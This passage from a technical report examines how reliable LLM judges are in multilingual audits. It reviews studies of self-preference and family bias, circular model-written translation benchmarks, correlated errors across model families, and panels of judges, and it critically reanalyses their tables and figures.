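On the translated test, GPT-4o seems to judge Japanese and Arabic about as well as English. On *MM-Eval*, it is four points worse in Japanese and eight points worse in Arabic. It scores only 60.5% in Swahili and 58.2% in Telugu, which the translated test does not include. The tests contain different tasks, so translation may not explain the whole difference. Still, a team that used only the translated test would have little reason to doubt its model's grading in Arabic.

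### How often researchers check their judges

The obvious precaution is to compare the grader with human labels in each language before relying on it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the 2026 survey of multilingual studies, examined whether researchers do this. The survey searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and found 650 papers that mentioned model judges. Only 49 of them also mentioned multilingual work or low-resource languages. Reading these narrowed the set to the 33 in which a model evaluated someone's output.

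More than half of the 33 papers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. A paper would count even if its researchers checked the judge only in Spanish and Hindi and then used it in ten more languages. According to the survey, evidence of high agreement between judges and people often covers only a few languages, and human validation is often inadequate in the languages where models are weakest.

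About 45% of the studies relied on a single judge family, and the survey lists only one paper that combined the verdicts of several judges into a final label. Two papers found in the search deliberately avoided model judges, one citing models' tendency to favour their own output and the other citing their low reliability in low-resource languages.

The survey's search would have missed papers that mention a judge only in the main text, and it did not cover audits inside companies. The survey cites one study that used a model to check the quality of human translations into low-resource languages, even though the translators probably knew those languages better than the model did.

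## Experiments in which one model writes, takes and grades the test

When one model builds, processes and grades a test, the results can favour it in two ways. The test may contain material that the model handles unusually well, and the model may score its own output too highly. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks* (also known as *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*).

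The experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts for each of six translation directions: from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. The prompts varied the topic, style and length. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the text scored the translations from 1 to 6. That model had usually also written a reference translation, but did not use it for grading.

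The writer of the texts corresponds to an audit's builder, the translator to its processor and the scorer to its grader. Claude fills all three roles when it translates a text from its own test. Gemini and GPT translate the same text, which allows a comparison that is missing from an audit of a single pipeline.

### The bias score

For each text, the researchers converted the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, and then averaged each model's ranks over the whole test. The bias score of a model M is

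bias(M) = (M's average rank on its own test) − (mean of M's average ranks on the other models' tests)

A negative score means that the model ranks better on its own test than on the others. For Bemba into English, the average ranks were:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

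Claude's average rank is 1.17 on its own test, 1.64 on Gemini's and 1.93 on GPT's. The mean of the last two is 1.785, so Claude's bias score is 1.17 − 1.785, or about −0.62. Each model ranks first on the test it made. A team that relied on Claude's test would choose Claude, although it comes last on the other two.

Ties were common. Without them, the three ranks in each column would add up to 6, but the totals range from 3.85 to 4.63, so tied translations must have shared the better rank. Gemini's 1.00 therefore means that other translations almost never beat its own on its own test, though some may have tied with them.

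### Separating the test from the grading

To isolate the builder's effect, Xu and colleagues kept the model-written texts but had MetricX score the translations. MetricX is a neural metric that compares a translation with its source. To isolate the grader's effect, they had the models grade translations of human-written texts from FLORES. The bias scores, averaged over the four directions into English, were:

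| What the model did besides translating | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote and graded the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Graded a human-written test | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

The first row suggests that a model can gain an advantage just by writing the test. If so, an audit team that replaced only its grader would keep part of the bias. (Elsewhere the paper gives Gemini's figure in this row as −0.17.)

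Xu and colleagues describe the effects of writing and grading the test as additive and say that combining the roles amplifies the bias. Their figures only partly support this. Bias increased when a model also graded its own test, but by 0.457 for Claude and only 0.055 for GPT. For Gemini and GPT, grading a human-written test produced more bias than holding both roles. The researchers caution that the human-written condition used different texts and is not directly comparable. MetricX probably also produces fewer ties than a six-point scale, which would affect the ranks. Both roles seem to matter, but the results do not show how their effects combine.

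Gemini's bias score in Kurdish was near zero (0.005) because two opposite differences cancelled out. Compared with the average of the other two tests, Claude's test ranked Gemini 0.219 better and GPT's ranked it 0.215 worse. The score can therefore be near zero even when the tests disagree considerably.

### Why a model does well on its own texts

A model that writes a text and its translation together may choose sentences it can translate. Xu and colleagues call this translatability bias. To look for it, they also asked the models to write only the source texts. On MetricX, where a score closer to zero means fewer errors, translations of Gemini's Bemba texts scored −8.49 when Gemini wrote only the source and −2.73 when it wrote both. The difference was much smaller for GPT's texts (−5.33 and −4.76) and Claude's (−4.07 and −3.89).

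An audit team could cause the same problem by asking a model in one prompt for both a Japanese reply and its English meaning. The model might avoid replies that are hard to translate into English, and the audit would lose some of its most useful items.

Translatability bias does not explain the bias scores very well, because a text that is easy for every translator gives its writer no advantage in rank. When the models wrote only source texts in Bemba and Aymara, all three still ranked better on their own tests, and the bias was larger than before in four of the six cases. Claude's score for Bemba, for example, went from −0.617 to −0.763.

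Xu and colleagues consider generation bias more fundamental. In a language it handles poorly, a model may write in a narrow style of its own, which they compare to a dialect. The same model may then translate text in this style better than other models and give its own translation a higher score.

The researchers tested whether each model had a distinctive style by measuring how similar its texts were to one another and to other models' texts. They used chrF, which counts short sequences of characters that two texts share. For each text, they averaged the five highest chrF scores against other texts by the same model, then averaged the results over all the model's texts. They did the same against the texts of each of the other models. GPT's Aymara texts scored 40.8 against one another, but 33.5 against Gemini's and 32.4 against Claude's. Claude's were less distinctive, scoring 42.3 against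 one another and 39.6 against Gemini's. The models' English texts showed no clear pattern of this kind.

Some of the texts broke down. In an Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated the word *lurawinak* dozens of times. Its English translation left out the repetition and ended with a normal sentence about using phones for "various other activities". A reviewer who saw only the English would not know that the Aymara text was broken.

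About 22% of Gemini's texts had this fault, but none of Claude's did. The paper suggests that Gemini is better than other models at repairing its own broken texts, but the evidence is weak. Going by the published percentages, Gemini repaired 12 of its 89 broken texts, while GPT repaired eight of them and Claude five. Of GPT's 23 broken texts, GPT and Gemini each repaired four and Claude repaired five, so GPT had no such advantage with its own texts. Repetition cannot explain Claude's bias, which was the largest of the three in both languages when the models wrote only source texts.

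In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that models score higher on tests they generated themselves. They attribute this to the questions' subjects, the language style and wrong labels. Wrong labels could not affect the translation experiment, because its graders had no answer key, but they could affect an audit that uses one.

### Translating into and out of English

The bias was much smaller when the models wrote the test in English:

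| Direction | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba into English | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| English into Bemba | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Aymara into English | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.62 |
| English into Aymara | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.07 |

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' command of English. They measured vocabulary variety by dividing each text's number of different words by its total number of words. The averages for any two models were at most 0.19 standard deviations apart in English, but 0.66 to 1.49 apart in the low-resource languages. This fits the idea that each model relies on its own limited patterns in those languages.

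This matters for elicitation pipelines because many translate answers into English. If a model writes the audit's Yorùbá replies and a pipeline from the same family translates them, the audit resembles the translation direction with more bias.

Weak grading could explain part of the difference, though. When the models translate out of English, the grader has to judge text in Bemba or Aymara. If it cannot distinguish good translations from bad ones, its scores may be nearly random, which would favour no model and produce a bias score near zero. MetricX could have the same problem.

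Xu and colleagues tested whether the bias extended beyond translation by having the models write, answer and grade open-ended prompts like those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They report almost no bias in English and Korean and much more in Bemba and Aymara. Gemini's scores (−0.018 in English and −0.385 in Bemba) and Claude's (0.005 and −0.180) fit this pattern, but GPT favoured itself about equally in English (−0.205), Korean (−0.208) and Bemba (−0.218).

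The method has a different limit in Chinese-to-English translation, where Gemini gave its own translations an average of 6.000 on a scale from 1 to 6 and those of GPT and Claude 5.998. Xu and colleagues reasonably concluded that such scores leave little room to measure bias. If Gemini had misread some of the Chinese, its near-perfect scores would not have revealed the errors either, and the bias score would still have been tiny.

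### Choosing more varied texts

If narrow, repetitive writing causes some of the bias, more varied texts should reduce it. Xu and colleagues generated four times as many Bemba and Aymara texts as they needed. They then compared the texts least similar to the model's other output with the most similar texts and a random selection:

| Grader | Texts chosen | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
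| MetricX | Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| MetricX | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| MetricX | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| The model itself | Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| The model itself | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| The model itself | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The paper describes the improvement with MetricX as strongest for Gemini and GPT and "more modest for Claude", but its own figures show the largest improvement for Claude. Between the most similar and the most varied texts, the score changed by 0.250 for Claude, whose bias disappeared, compared with 0.101 for GPT and 0.070 for Gemini.

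A team would more likely start with a random selection than with the most repetitive texts. Measured against a random selection, the filter reduced bias much less, especially when the model also graded. In that case, Gemini's bias fell by 0.092 and Claude's by only 0.016, while GPT's rose slightly. Varied texts are useful, but they do little to reduce a grader's preference for its own work.

The filter is also limited to what the model has written. If a model never uses *kekkō desu* as a refusal, choosing the most varied quarter of its refusals will not add the phrase. Xu and colleagues suggest having a different model paraphrase the texts, but warn that this could introduce the second model's biases.

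### What the rankings can establish

No human judged the quality of the translations. The bias score uses the rankings from the other two models' tests as a substitute, and those tests have biases of their own. Suppose that all three models translate equally well, that Gemini's and Claude's tests are fair, and that GPT's test always puts GPT first. With no ties, every model averages 2 on the fair tests, while Gemini and Claude average 2.5 on GPT's. Claude's bias score is then

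2 − (2 + 2.5)/2 = −0.25

even though Claude's test does nothing to favour Claude. GPT's favouritism has spilled over into Claude's score. If all three tests favoured their makers equally, this spillover would account for a third of each score. It could explain much of the −0.093 that Claude received for writing the test, but not Claude's −0.550 when it also graded.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be better and would help separate favouritism from real differences in quality. They defend the substitute on the grounds that human evaluation is often impractical in the languages where teams most want model-written tests. They also note that the bias persisted with MetricX, which they describe as independent of the three model families. Google developed MetricX, so it may not be independent of Gemini, but that would not explain why GPT had the largest bias under it. Spillover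 cannot explain all three scores either, because it occurs only if at least one test favours the model that wrote it.

The experiment covers only three models, all from 2025, so the effect sizes may differ for current models. As with the model judges in the WMT25 shared task, a ranking of several systems does not show which answers one pipeline got wrong. If all three models wrongly translated *kekkō desu* as "That's fine" and gave one another full marks, they would tie and the bias score would be zero. A model could also rank first on its own test because the grader favoured its style, even if the grader missed no errors of meaning. The experiment is good evidence that a verdict can depend on which model made the test, but it does not measure how many errors a circular audit misses.

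Model-written tests can still be useful when the systems under test differ clearly in quality. In Bemba, tests written by Gemini, GPT and Claude all ranked three open-weight models the same way, with Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. Each model's average rank was also similar across the tests, except that Qwen3 ranked somewhat lower on GPT's. Gemini's test showed no special bias toward Gemma, another Google model. An audit team could therefore use such a test to rule out a very weak model, then use better evidence to choose among the strong ones.

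### Tests of newer models

Research on 2026 models has mostly examined the roles separately. In *RankJudge* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations, one of which contained a deliberate flaw. Twenty-one models had to identify the worse conversation, the turn that contained the flaw and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 came second and Claude Opus 4.7 eleventh. When Opus wrote a new set, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the other 19 models kept almost the same order. The new set had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the original, but chance is unlikely to have caused both changes when the other 19 rankings were so stable. The instructions for each pair fixed the right answer, so no model did the grading, and each model's advantage on its own test must have come from how the test was made.

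The builder's effect is harder to interpret when the tests differ in difficulty. Khudov (2026) built *OenoBench* by having models from five families turn verified facts about wine into multiple-choice questions. Claude models were 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate on questions written by Claude than on other questions. OpenAI's models showed no clear difference, and Google's did 6 to 10 points worse on their own family's questions. But Google's questions were harder for every family, so the lower scores do not rule out an advantage for Google's models. Claude's questions were easier only for Claude models, which is better evidence of a builder's effect.

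*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) found that models did not do significantly better on questions proposed by their own family. The questions were about software version numbers, and software determined the answers, so a proposer's mistakes could not enter the key. Each family proposed only 60 questions, so the result is weak evidence of no effect. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own family's questions, but the difference was not significant with so few questions.

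Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested the grader's role in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They had eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answer 620 real questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the authorship hidden. Much as Xu and colleagues did, they compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking by the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

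Every judge ranked the same answers to human-written questions, so a builder's effect cannot explain this result. Spillover is also a smaller problem with eight models. If all eight favoured themselves equally, spillover would account for an eighth of the score instead of a third. Removing the grading criteria or revealing who wrote each answer made almost no difference. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' judgements, so they could not establish which judges ranked the answers correctly.

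Other tests found much less favouritism. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a program checked whether models had used software tools correctly, so the standard did not depend on any judge. GPT-5.4 overrated its own accuracy by only 0.012 on average, within the range for its ratings of four other models. But when it judged whether the tools were used in the right order, it overrated itself by 0.172, and no other model by more than 0.008. *M-GATE* also found a small average effect, concentrated in one of its three judges. An audit should therefore report results for each judge and each type of error, since a small average can hide a large bias in one of them.

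Some of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers may come from uncertainty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, examined cases in which a judge chose its own wrong answer over a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how likely the judge was to choose it. The probability was often similar. On one set of reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B showed a 33.5% preference for its own wrong answers in the original test, but it was even more likely to choose other models' wrong answers. Across their experiments, which used mostly older models, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

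This would make graders less biased towards their own family, but not more reliable in an audit. An earlier study, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), found that judges were especially likely to favour their own wrong answers on questions they handled badly. In an audit, a pipeline from the same family is likely to fail on those same questions.

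## Whether a second model family makes the audit independent

The usual remedy for circularity is to give one of the three roles to another developer's model. A team whose pipeline runs on Claude might have a GPT model grade the output or translate the test items. This could reduce family preference, shared errors, or both.

### How much judges favour their relatives

A judge may score its relatives highly because they deserve it, so researchers have to separate family preference from quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to do this. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness. The same nine models then rated the answers too. The researchers fitted a regression that was roughly

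judge's score = baseline + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias

The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term applies only when another model from the judge's family wrote it. Each judge has its own baseline and slope, so a judge that is lenient toward all models does not count as biased.

GPT and Claude judges overrated models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness. The effects were small, but they could still change a ranking because most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for example, were about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the self-bias. The method assumes that people and model judges share other preferences, such as for long answers. If they don't, the regression can mistake a difference in preferences for family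 bias or hide real family bias.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found family preference in all four open-weight families they tested, including Llama. Judges compared pairs of answers to 194 English prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, and no judge rated its own answers. The table gives the share of support each family's answers received, counting a tie as half a win.

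| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Comparing different judges on the same answers keeps differences in answer quality from looking like bias. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would instead make Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4 points), mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

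Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each word or word fragment in the first 400 characters. The typical probability was about 50% for a related model's text and 25% for other text. When they added predictability to their regression, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, so a smaller family effect remained. They don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the preference, since something else could make a related model's text more predictable and also lead the judge to prefer it.

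If models favour their own output largely because it is predictable to them, a grader from another company could still favour the pipeline's output, provided the two models write alike.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of family preference. It used DeepSeek V3.2 to grade several models, including DeepSeek R1 from the same family, and compared the scores with those from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The two judges' scores differed by an average of 0.128 for DeepSeek R1, 0.122 for QwQ and 0.114 for Llama. The paper contradicts itself about which judge gave the higher scores, but the gap for DeepSeek R1 was similar to the others in either case. The models had to list causes and effects found in academic papers instead of writing prose, which may have left little room for a judge to favor a particular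 style, and a pipeline that returns only category labels would leave even less.

Because graders may favor output from their own model family, choosing one from another family is a sensible precaution, especially for summaries. The evidence that this also prevents shared errors is much weaker.

### How often different families make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across all pairs of the 71 models on HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. Across all pairs of the 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where questions usually had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

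Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options tempt almost everyone. Errors in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement, since two models that were both right would count as making the same mistake. Comparing pairs from the same company with pairs from different companies is more useful for an audit. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, and coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6.

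Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5 points. The mistakes that more accurate models still make are more alike.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers at a time as the key for grading the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Many audits would have the same setup, with a large model grading a smaller, cheaper one.

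Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity between models directly. Their measure, CAPA (κₚ), has the same form as the kappa statistic that Fu and Liu used, but defines observed and expected agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, if two models each get 70% of four-option questions right, their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, κₚ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

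Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because the similar models were also more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, each judge still showed a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

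Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias. But their judges relied only on their own knowledge, so a judge that shared a model's mistake would have approved it without favouring that model. The experiment can't show whether favouritism or shared mistakes explain the result, and either would hide errors in an audit. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

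Most of these models are now old, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern in recent ones. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, along with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On all seven collections that used graded scales, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the three language models repeated its verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

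On one of the collections, essays by people learning English, the three language models matched the human label in only 14% to 30% of cases, while individual human raters matched their colleagues' average in 51%. The four judges' agreement was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges and the human raters worked from different instructions, so some of this pattern may come from a shared, non-human way of using the scale rather than from misreading. Even so, a team that used one of these judges to confirm another would have gained false confidence.

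### Changing the family or improving the accuracy

Gorbett and colleagues tested the remedy most directly by comparing pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They used their probes, which are classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression.

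| Probe | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Correlation between errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean | False claims both models accepted | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Correlation between errors | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic | False claims both models accepted | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairs of models from different families had less correlated errors than same-family pairs. But the rate at which both models accepted false claims was less than one percentage point lower with one probe and half a point higher with the other.

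The rise came from two of the five families that contained only one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues excluded them, joint acceptance with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With mass-mean probes, it still fell from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for cross-family pairs. That drop was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size, though this left much less data.

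Even with the weaker models excluded, the gain from using a second family is small because correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors. Two imperfect models would make the other half by chance, and only better accuracy reduces it. With mass-mean probes, joint errors due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims when the families differed, while those due to chance rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%.

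Improving accuracy had a larger effect. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' own yes-or-no answers with mass-mean probes, joint acceptance fell from 13.3% to 9.1% because the probes were right more often. The probes' errors were still at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers.

The same trade-off applies to choosing a grader. Suppose a pipeline misreads 100 of 1,000 replies. With the joint-error formula from earlier in the report, a team could expect results like these:

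| Grader | Replies it is prone to misread | Error correlation with the pipeline | Pipeline errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.4 | 46 |
| Another family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.3 | 37 |
| Another family, less accurate | 30% | 0.3 | 71 |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.4 | 31 |
| Another family, more accurate | 5% | 0.3 | 25 |

The numbers are illustrative, and in practice the correlation would probably change with accuracy. If the two graders are equally accurate, the one from the other family is the better choice. But a much weaker grader could let more errors through, and that may be all a team can find for Yorùbá.

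Joint acceptance also varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between the same-family and cross-family averages. A team therefore can't infer much from an average about the two models it has chosen. These results come from probes that Gorbett and colleagues trained on the same labelled claims, and graders that write out their verdicts might behave differently.

### An experiment in which another family did better

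In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. They gave models factual multiple-choice questions along with a misleading cue. The cue might say that most people chose a certain answer (bandwagon), that experts recommended it (authority) or that the user believed it (sycophancy), or it might add an irrelevant remark (distraction). A second model then read the first one's reasoning and gave the final answer. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct.

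| Who answered | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B alone | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen 7B, checked by Qwen 72B | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 72B, checked by GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen 72B, checked by Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

GPT-4o did better than the same-family check on three of the four biases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the same-family check started from the answers of a much smaller model. The lead on distraction is about three questions out of 200, and on those questions Qwen 72B did best with no check. The lead on authority, almost nine points, is more convincing.

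Results for the other checkers make it hard to attribute the improvement to the change of family. Wang and colleagues tried five models from other families on all four biases, and only seven of the 20 combinations beat Qwen 72B working alone. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of the bandwagon questions correctly by itself, but only 40% after reading Qwen's reasoning. Copying Qwen's answers would have scored about 83%, so Kimi seems to have replaced many of Qwen's correct answers with wrong ones.

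The researchers also used responses to five prompts to estimate how differently the models behave. GPT-4o, the best checker on three biases, was about as close to the Qwen models as they were to each other. Kimi, the worst checker on two, was the most distant of all the models. Five prompts give only a rough estimate of similarity, but these results don't support choosing a checker because it behaves differently from Qwen.

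Choosing the checker by its results did work. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to find a good checker for each type of bias, then tested that choice on the other half. This raised average accuracy to 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o was always the checker and 80.5% with no check. An audit team could do the same for indirect refusals or sarcasm, but only if it already had some replies with trustworthy labels.

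### Panels of judges

Some teams let several judges vote. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Most of the items asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

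effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. On the main dataset, r was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The first five judges provided 90% of that. As k grows, the number of equivalent votes approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only about 2.6.

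The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items on the main dataset, but 29 of those labels were wrong.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable minority readings. The panel might have scored better on easier items, but an audit of polite refusals would also contain many replies that are hard to interpret.

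A panel still has some value for a team without human labels, which cannot know which judge is best, because a vote protects it from relying on the worst one. A mixed panel can also dilute family preference, but this depends on which models are in it. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise results changed when they replaced a balanced panel of four families with one in which a single judge was related to one of the two candidates.

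Better ways of combining the judges' votes helped little in Kohli's tests. Giving more weight to accurate judges, or estimating their error rates with the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the method could use the correct answers. Newer methods such as *CARE* are meant to model influences the judges share, such as a bias toward long answers. Kohli reports that *CARE* reduced error by up to 25% in its developers' own tests. Like the Dawid–Skene method, these newer methods still rely on assumptions about how the errors arise.

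### Why brand names are a poor guide to lineage

Two models with different names may have more in common than their developers disclose. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the models. An audit that used one as the pipeline and the other as the grader would have appeared to involve two families, but the grader would have caught almost none of those errors.

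In other cases the link is public but easy to overlook. Perplexity's Decider, another model that Rao and Callison-Burch tested as a judge, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen that Perplexity trained further. The name of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models in the *Chain-of-Models* study, includes two developers' brands. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so a distilled model can be built on one company's model and behave like another's.

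Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judge models favour models trained on the output of a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of a Mistral model and a Qwen model on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the resulting models against one another.

The score measures how much a student model gains from being judged by a related model. If a student trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does, its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 20% above that average. The score is the average of this figure and the corresponding one for the student trained on Gemini's answers.

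| Judges compared | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In two of the three comparisons, the judges clearly favoured their own students, even though every student was nominally a Mistral or Qwen model. The third, between GPT-4o and Llama, showed almost no such preference. That result shows only that the two judges gave similar verdicts, either because neither favoured its own student or because both rated the same kind of writing highly. The preference grew with the share of model-written text in the training data. Li and colleagues point out that most developers don't disclose their training data, so a team usually can't check for this kind of link.

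Shared web text is another possible source of common errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro attributes to overlapping web data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures. The study did not test these explanations. The figure also probably overstates how much the models share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have errors with a correlation of 1 without sharing any particular misconception.

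### What the English results leave unknown

Nearly all this research on errors shared across model families used English text, and none of it reports how error correlation varies by language. The cross-family figures of 0.26 and 0.35 that Gorbett and colleagues measured, and the 2.2 effective votes in Kohli's panel, may not apply to Tamil or Yorùbá.

The overlap could be larger in those languages. Models make more mistakes in languages they have learned poorly, which increases the number of joint errors even if the correlation stays the same. Many models are also trained mainly on English, so they may all tend to read an idiom word for word. But Kim and colleagues found that less accurate models agreed less on their wrong answers. If the mistakes of weak models are more haphazard in Yorùbá, a second family might expose more of them than it would in English.

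Family preference might also be stronger in low-resource languages. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, models wrote in more distinctive styles in Aymara than in English, so a grader might predict Aymara text from other models in its family much more easily than text from models outside it. Nobody has tested this explanation in Aymara.

In the WMT25 shared task, the automatic ranking overrated the translations into Egyptian Arabic even though it used judges from two developers, OpenAI and Cohere.

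## Human evidence that can expose shared errors

Human raters noticed the problem in Egyptian Arabic because they could read the translations without a model's help. An audit can use this kind of knowledge in several places, and each exposes different errors.

| Human evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test items written by native speakers | Expressions absent from a model-written test | Mistakes by the grader |
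| Human reference labels for real replies | Pipeline errors that the grader approved | Expressions too rare to appear in the sample |
| Planted errors | How often the grader notices a known mistake | Kinds of error that nobody planted |

In the housing survey, a Japanese speaker who labelled real replies would notice a misread *kekkō desu* if the sample contained one. If a speaker deliberately labelled the phrase "accepts", the team would learn whether the grader approved that label.

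### Items written by native speakers

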